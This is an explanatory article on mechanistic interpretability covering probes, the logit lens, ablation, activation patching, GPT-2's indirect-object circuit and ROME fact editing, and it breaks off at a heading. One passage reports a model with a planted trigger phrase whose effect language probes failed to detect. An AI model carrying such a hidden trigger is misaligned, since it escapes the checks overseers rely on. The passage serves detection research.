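# How trained models store and retrieve learned capabilities

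## How a transformer computes, and how researchers test what its parts do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the scores fit a very large body of writing. Training also gives the model its capabilities, which consist of facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, and skills, such as addition or translation. Developers design the training but do not write in the facts themselves, and the finished model has no index of where they are stored.

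Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as breaking a network into parts, guessing what each part does, and then testing the guess. A guess based only on the model's answers can be badly wrong. One of the paper's examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

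### From tokens to logits

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model continues with "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running state at each token's position that every later layer reads from and adds to.

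Each layer holds two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the state x:

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (MLP output)

Each component adds to the state rather than overwriting it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that this additive structure lets researchers split the final prediction into contributions from single components.

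An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It forms a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at every position up to and including the current one, which gives each position a score. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors at those positions and adds the result to the residual stream. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Tower" and copy information about the landmark.

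The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each intermediate number corresponds to a neuron. A neuron's incoming weights act as a pattern to match, and its outgoing weights act as a vector to add when the pattern matches, much like the keys and values of a dictionary. This resemblance is one reason researchers looked for stored facts in MLP layers.

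After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position but uses only the last position's probabilities to choose the next token. To generate more than one token, it appends each new token to the text and runs again.

Within one pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text. The computation at "Eiffel" cannot use "Tower", which comes after it, and layer 10 cannot use anything that layer 20 computes. So if the weights that hold a fact are in layer 10, and the model computes which fact to retrieve only at layer 20, it cannot retrieve that fact during the rest of the pass unless a higher layer holds a copy. Generating a token gives the model another chance to retrieve the fact, because the new token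 enters at the bottom and every layer runs on it.

### Storage, retrieval and application

Storage means that a model's weights encode a fact or skill, retrieval means that the model brings it into the current computation, and application means that the model uses it to produce the output. If a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", the output alone doesn't show which of these failed. The weights may hold no association between the tower and Paris, the prompt may have failed to bring that association into the computation, or "Paris" may have appeared in the internal states without affecting the output.

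Claims about storage, retrieval and application need different evidence. To show that a model has stored a fact, researchers have to elicit it with a prompt that does not itself supply the fact, such as a rewording of the question. Failure on one prompt does not rule out storage, and even a right answer may be a guess, since "Paris" is a reasonable guess for any European landmark. To show that the model retrieves the fact for a particular prompt, researchers have to find it in the model's internal states for that prompt, at a specific layer and position. To show that the model applies the fact, they have to change that state and test whether the output changes as predicted. Lincroft and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model represents and what it uses.

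### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. To find out whether layer 10 contains information about which country a landmark is in, they run the model on many landmark prompts, save the layer-10 vector from each, and train a simple probe to predict the country from the vector. The model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the right country for landmarks outside its training set, the layer-10 vectors contain that information.

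High accuracy can be misleading, though, because a probe with enough parameters may memorise which words go with which labels, and words from the training set often reappear in the test set. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word has an arbitrary label. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels mostly reflects what the probe learned rather than what the model represents.

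A probe that passes this check can still pick up information that later layers ignore. A vector of several thousand numbers carries traces of many things, and the rest of the model may not use them all. This is why researchers often warn, as Sharkey and colleagues do, that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted trigger, a Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Their language probes classified the states as English through many of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the state at the last position, at any layer, removed the switch. The signal was present in a form that probes trained on ordinary French could not detect, so a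 probe's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally runs only after the last layer, to the state at an earlier layer, and so gives a ranked list of tokens for that layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This is suggestive of retrieval, but a token that ranks high at one layer may vanish later, and information that the model relies on need not look like any token at all. (Researchers have since applied a related tool, the Jacobian lens, to Claude models.)

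### Ablation

Ablation is the oldest way to test whether a model uses a component. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and see what the model then does worse. The average is slightly better because zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

Ablation is imprecise. As a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its internal states encode that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it is a statement about location. Removing a component that matters for any of these may make the answer worse, so a worse answer doesn't show which of them the component handled. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other heads, known as backup heads, sometimes take over part of the removed component's work.

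### Activation patching, with a worked example

Activation patching replaces a state with the corresponding state from another prompt, so that researchers can choose what changes. The standard procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out, takes three runs:

1. A clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which saves the internal states.
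2. A corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in".
3. A patched run on the corrupted prompt, with one state replaced by its saved counterpart from the clean run.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up. A common measure of the result is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Say that it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. (These numbers are invented.) The share restored is

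(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 50%.

A share of 0% means that the patch had no effect, and 100% means that it restored the full clean preference. A share of 50% does not mean that half the fact is stored at the patched location, because the patched state may have received everything it carries from earlier layers. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer restores 100% for any prompt pair, so the result can't show where the fact came from.

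Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring back the answer when everything outside the patch starts out wrong. Putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary, that is, whether the answer is lost without it even when everything else is right. Heimersheim and Nanda use a component C that depends on two others, A and B, to show how much the results of the two tests can differ.

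| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Remove A alone from a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect, since B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| C needs either one | The answer returns | No effect, since B is still right |

Their toy example for the first row is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Removal identifies both the head and the neuron, but restoration identifies only the neuron, because the head's output has no effect without "Peace".

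*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation, in which the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term. The interaction term measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the invented example, restoring the state raised the logit difference by 3 points (from −2 to 1). If removing the same state from the clean run lowers it by only 1 point (from 4 to 3), the interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. A negative interaction can occur when other components compensate for the missing one.

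How much this matters depends on how much the two prompts differ. When they differed by a single word, as with singular and plural subjects, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two experiments gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads (a rank correlation of 0.996). When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.15, in GPT-2 medium on a task about naming the right person in a sentence. In such cases, a ranking from only one kind of experiment is weak evidence of which heads are important.

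### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal states to make some behaviour more or less likely. One simple recipe takes the average state over prompts that show the behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that do not, and adds a multiple of the difference:

new state = old state + α × (average with − average without)

The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering. Steering does not change the weights, so if it elicits a skill that ordinary prompts did not, and the skill works on new inputs, that is decent evidence that the weights already held most of the procedure. The evidence is weaker for a single fact, because a vector made from prompts about Paris may itself supply the answer "Paris". Successful steering also does not show that the model uses this direction without steering.

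### More features than dimensions

Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. The features then interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are active at once.

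A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to undo this packing. It expands a state x into a much longer list of feature activations a, and then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. Its training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the activations in a),

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second pushes most activations to zero. With luck, each surviving feature stands for one recognisable thing, and researchers can ablate or patch it as they would a neuron. The rebuilt state is never quite the original, however.

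### How patching goes wrong

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that handle which leader it is. It misses components that register "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because they do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation locates the components that handle language, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that handle which attribute to give.

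Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some add random noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with swaps. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal working, though they do not call the noise result an illusion, and they recommend swaps where possible.

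The result of a patching experiment also depends on the metric. Probability is an intuitive choice but often a poor one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because if corruption has already pushed the probability to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Accuracy is cruder still. In the invented example, a patch that restored 50% of the logit difference had already put "Paris" above "Rome", so a simple count of which city ranks higher would record complete success. The logit difference avoids these problems, but it also rises when a patch merely lowers the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and checking the individual logits.

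Patching may create a state that the model would never produce, and this problem is the hardest to rule out. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily it happens. If the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r, a patched state that takes its first coordinate from a point on the right-hand edge and its second from a point on the top edge lies about 1.4r from the centre, outside the disc. They also found such departures from natural states in practice, including in states that sparse autoencoders had reconstructed. A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never does, because the model may then produce the expected answer for a reason unrelated to how it usually works.

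Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive. They planted hidden pathways in four models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of distance from the model's natural states identified these cases less accurately than chance. Holding later neurons within their natural range and measuring how much of the effect remained was a better test.

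By that test, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open research models) relied on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% in one setting, where an optimiser searched for a direction to patch but could not use the main natural directions. These results are fairly reassuring for plain patching in small models, but less so for optimised searches. The test is unreliable when each neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures could be underestimates.

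### From single parts to circuits

Researchers who patch many components usually want to assemble a circuit, a set of connected components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a sensible standard for such claims: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

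Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, come close to that standard. They used pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. In each of four models, they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that restored at least 85% of the preference, using the formula from the worked example. The circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing, and removing the circuits damaged the behaviour. The circuits transferred unevenly to related tasks about living and non-living things, so they are partly specific to the sentence pattern that Punzo and colleagues chose.

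A circuit that passes such tests may well be one of several that would do equally well, even if a paper presents it as "the" circuit for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of input also found different circuits.

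## The circuit that names the right person in a sentence

A competent reader completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. It needs no stored facts, because both names are in the prompt, but it does need the skill of working out which name has occurred only once and copying it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this skill to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

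Their test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it was higher 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because it ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at about 80%, presumably lower than 99.3% because some other word sometimes ranked first.

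### Path patching

Activation patching, which swaps in a state from another prompt, can show that a head matters but not how its effect reaches the answer. The head may raise the logit for "Mary" itself, or it may only change where a later head attends. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. To measure the direct effect of head A on a later head B, they ran the model four times:

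1. On the original sentence, saving every head's output.
2. On the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", again saving every output.
3. On the original sentence, with A's output from run 2 and every other head fixed at its output from run 1. They recorded what B's query, key or value vector would have been.
4. On the original sentence once more, with the recorded vector in B, while everything after B responded normally.

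The drop in the logit difference in the fourth run measures how much the answer depends on the route from A to B. B can also be the final logits, so Wang and colleagues started there. They found the heads that affected the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, working backward through the model. These runs all recompute the MLPs, so a "direct" route may still pass through an MLP.

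### The seven classes of heads

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this signal to the final word, "to", and so steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
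| Name mover | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary", and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name mover heads are missing |

The name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed single names through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name mover heads do the opposite. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, which would reduce the training penalty when the model is wrong.

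The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. If "Mary" and the first "John" trade places, the repeated name stays the same but its earlier position changes. Outputs from such sentences lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now ranked "John" above "Mary". Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it only to 2.45. The heads therefore mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared.

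This pointer comes from the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. Altering the position information in their outputs caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while altering only the names caused one less than 8% as large. It remains unclear how the induction heads produce a pointer, since researchers knew them for a different function, predicting that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before.

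### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify three name mover heads as the main direct source of the right answer. When they then removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so this test alone would have made the heads seem almost irrelevant.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effects and named them backup name mover heads. Four of these behave much like name mover heads even in the intact model, and the other four are more mixed. The negative name mover heads also became less negative, and one of them began to support the right name.

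Because of these backups, ablation understates a component's importance. To find out what a component contributes when it is present, researchers have to remove the backups too, or measure its direct effect in the intact model. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favours models that can do without any one part.

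### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C outputs its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The heads in C and all the MLPs still work normally.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The circuit's score, F(C), was 0.46 below the model's score, F(M), of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

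A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Researchers can detect this by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, then comparing F(C without K) with F(M without K). If K is the mechanism in the circuit, the circuit can no longer do the task, but the model still can because it has the other mechanism.

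Wang and colleagues found only small differences when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when they chose K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of this test. Nobody has a neat description of what is missing, because the sets that produced the large differences mixed heads from several classes.

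The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. Removing a single name mover head may do little while the others are present, so the test first removes some set of heads K and then measures the effect of removing one more. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a K for which this effect was at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and some heads only slightly exceed it.

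A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Both circuits did about equally badly under the adversarial search.

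### The same heads in a different task

If a model had separate machinery for every task, studying the circuit for one sentence pattern would reveal little about other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the name circuit's parts in a second task. In this task, the prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them, such as the pencil. GPT-2 small does poorly at this, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium, where they first reproduced the name circuit with minor differences.

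The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word (the person's name, or "pencil") and mover heads copy the answer. The main difference is in the step between, where inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the first task, while in the colour task three "content gatherer" heads collect information about which object the question concerns and steer the mover heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours.

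GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on colours was initially only 49.6%, even though it always chose one of the three colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help reject the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

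The improvement is not very impressive as a repair, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so intervening on this head alone unsurprisingly raised accuracy, to 78.1%. The 81.5% accuracy from intervening on the inhibition heads alone is more informative, because most of their effect has to pass through later heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

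GPT-2 Medium thus has a working inhibition mechanism in its weights but does not apply it to colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

Reuse was much lower in other comparisons. Only 17% of the components in the circuit for choosing a later year overlapped with the name circuit, as did 25% of those in the circuit for capital cities. In GPT-2 Large, the name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, though several heads did the same job in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues had picked the colour task because its strategy looked similar, so 78% is probably near the high end for reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects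 in Transformers* (2026) cites later work in which the name circuit, with some extra connections, carried over to reworded prompts, and cautions against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Two tasks might share heads because they use the same method, or only because the model needs those heads for nearly everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by studying five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: naming the indirect object, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, copying a colour label, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

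For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The scoring method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. A task's circuit contained the components found in at least half of its examples' circuits. They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. They measured specificity by comparing the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed with the average loss when another task's circuit is removed. They repeated all this for individual MLP neurons and with a second scoring method, RelP.

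| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Extra damage from own circuit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit did barely more damage than removing another task's. Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but varied more between examples. Replacing the removed components' outputs with averages instead of zeros did not change this pattern.

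For a single task, the circuits found by two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A circuit diagram may therefore depend more on the researcher's method than on the task.

Much of the non-specific damage probably comes from removing MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's EAP-IG circuit had 24 components, usually including at least 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many would ruin almost any task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs alone and removed heads only at particular positions in the sentence, so Li and Subramani's result does not show that the 26-head circuit is equally unspecific. It does show that high overlap between two tasks' circuits is weak evidence of a shared method unless the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap much less. Merullo and colleagues had made such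 a comparison, but with only two other tasks.

Unlike the other neuron circuits, the one for the name task could be removed without changing accuracy. Li and Subramani then studied the task in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders. Accuracy again did not change when they removed the 256 features that most examples shared, but removing each example's own most important features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The model could still use the same heads in every example, since a head can carry "Mary" in one sentence and "Alice" in another.

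### Skill paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Path* that circuits include effects unrelated to the skill under study because the usual search keeps anything that helps preserve the model's output. For example, given "Generate a question with a", GPT-2 small predicts "question". It may be repeating the word that followed the earlier "a", but the topic, or the preceding "a" alone, may also make "question" likely.

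Chen, Yang and colleagues propose looking for skill paths, which are chains of connected components, and subtracting other influences. An earlier version of their paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024), describes the procedure for GPT-2 small. They first rewrite each layer as a sum of 29 parts. For each text, they delete every connection between parts that the model can lose without changing its top prediction. They do the same for two altered versions of the text, one without the pattern that calls for the skill and one with only the last token. They attribute a path to the skill if, in a large enough share of texts, it survives for the original but for neither altered version.

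Chen and colleagues applied this to three skills of increasing complexity: using the previous token, repeating an earlier sequence, and following a pattern set by examples in the prompt. They report that simpler skills lie in earlier layers and that the paths for complex skills include those for simpler ones.

Subtracting the background is sensible, but the removal test does not show that the paths are specific to each skill. Removing a skill's paths left the original prediction intact in at most 8% of samples, compared with 18% to 62% for random removals. However, it did just as much damage on samples that called for a different skill. This could be because the three skills are nested, so their paths overlap. A test on an unrelated skill would help settle this.

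### What the circuit locates

The best evidence for the name circuit as an explanation is that it predicted a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should make it err more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The model still preferred the right name in the other 77% of cases where both names were repeated. Repetition alone could not have distinguished the names in those cases, so the model must also use information that the circuit diagram leaves out.

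Wang and colleagues also did not work out what the MLPs contribute. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible.

The circuit is good evidence of how information about the repeated name reaches the output in these sentences, but much weaker evidence that the skill is stored in those 26 heads. Several of the heads do general work, such as copying a token or detecting a repetition, and the skill depends on how they combine. If someone deleted the name mover heads to remove the skill, the backup heads would preserve most of it, and the deletion would probably damage other tasks that need copying.

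## Recalling a fact about a named subject

The name circuit copies an answer from the prompt, but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to get the answer from its weights. Researchers usually divide such a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in a city) and an attribute (Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the attribute.

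### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum with one term per neuron (leaving out a constant):

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ)vₙ

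Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ are neuron i's incoming and outgoing weights. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, if the dot product is 3 for k₁, 0.5 for k₂ and negative for every other key, the output is 3v₁ + 0.5v₂.

Even an untrained MLP of this kind fits the formula, so the formula alone does not show that the layer stores anything. To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as text ending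 in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to find each value's top token, then checked whether it was the token that followed the key's best-matching text. The two tokens matched in up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers and almost never in the lower layers. The upper-layer rate is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values remain unexplained.

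A typical input also activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. So the comparison with a dictionary doesn't imply that each fact has its own entry. Also, "ends in 'substitutes'" isn't a fact about a subject, so researchers needed other experiments to test whether MLP layers store such facts.

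### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. For each of 1,000 factual statements, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from predicting the correct answer. They then restored the clean state at one layer and token position at a time.

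The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer with that state restored, minus its probability in the noisy run. On average, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring only the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected.

The last subject token is a sensible place for a lookup because it is the first position where the whole name is available to the model. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately, the MLP effect at this position peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6.

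They then restored states at this position while holding its MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the early states identify the subject but do not yet contain the fact, which the middle MLP layers then add. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that several of these layers each contribute some of the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

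Zhang and Nanda hardly saw the sharp peak in the MLP layers when they swapped in another subject instead of adding noise, so the peak depends partly on the noise. Causal tracing also cannot find components that respond only to the relation, because it corrupts only the subject.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

If a middle MLP layer stores facts as pairs of keys and values, changing one pair should change one fact. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. ROME changes W, the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, on the assumption that multiplying W by a subject's key gives a vector that encodes the subject's properties. A key here is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, not the incoming weights of one neuron.

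To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME goes through three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key k′.
2. It searches for an output vector v′ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
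3. It replaces W with a matrix W′ that turns k′ into exactly v′ and disturbs the layer's other pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

The matrix C records how the neuron activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k′ gives v′, as intended, because the added term becomes v′ − Wk′. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k′)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k′. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this structure can reveal which layer someone has edited.

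Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset that they built for the purpose. They measured how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, both on the original prompt and on rewordings. They also measured how often it still preferred the old answer for similar subjects, for which that answer remained true. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

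| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on rewordings | Old answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The edits also changed what the model wrote about related facts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the same field for another physicist. The edits work in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is"; changing that completion requires a second edit.

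ROME worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store facts. But the search in the second step chose v′ to force the new answer, so a successful edit mainly shows that a vector added at that point can control the output. The original fact could still have come from somewhere else.

### Three steps from subject to answer

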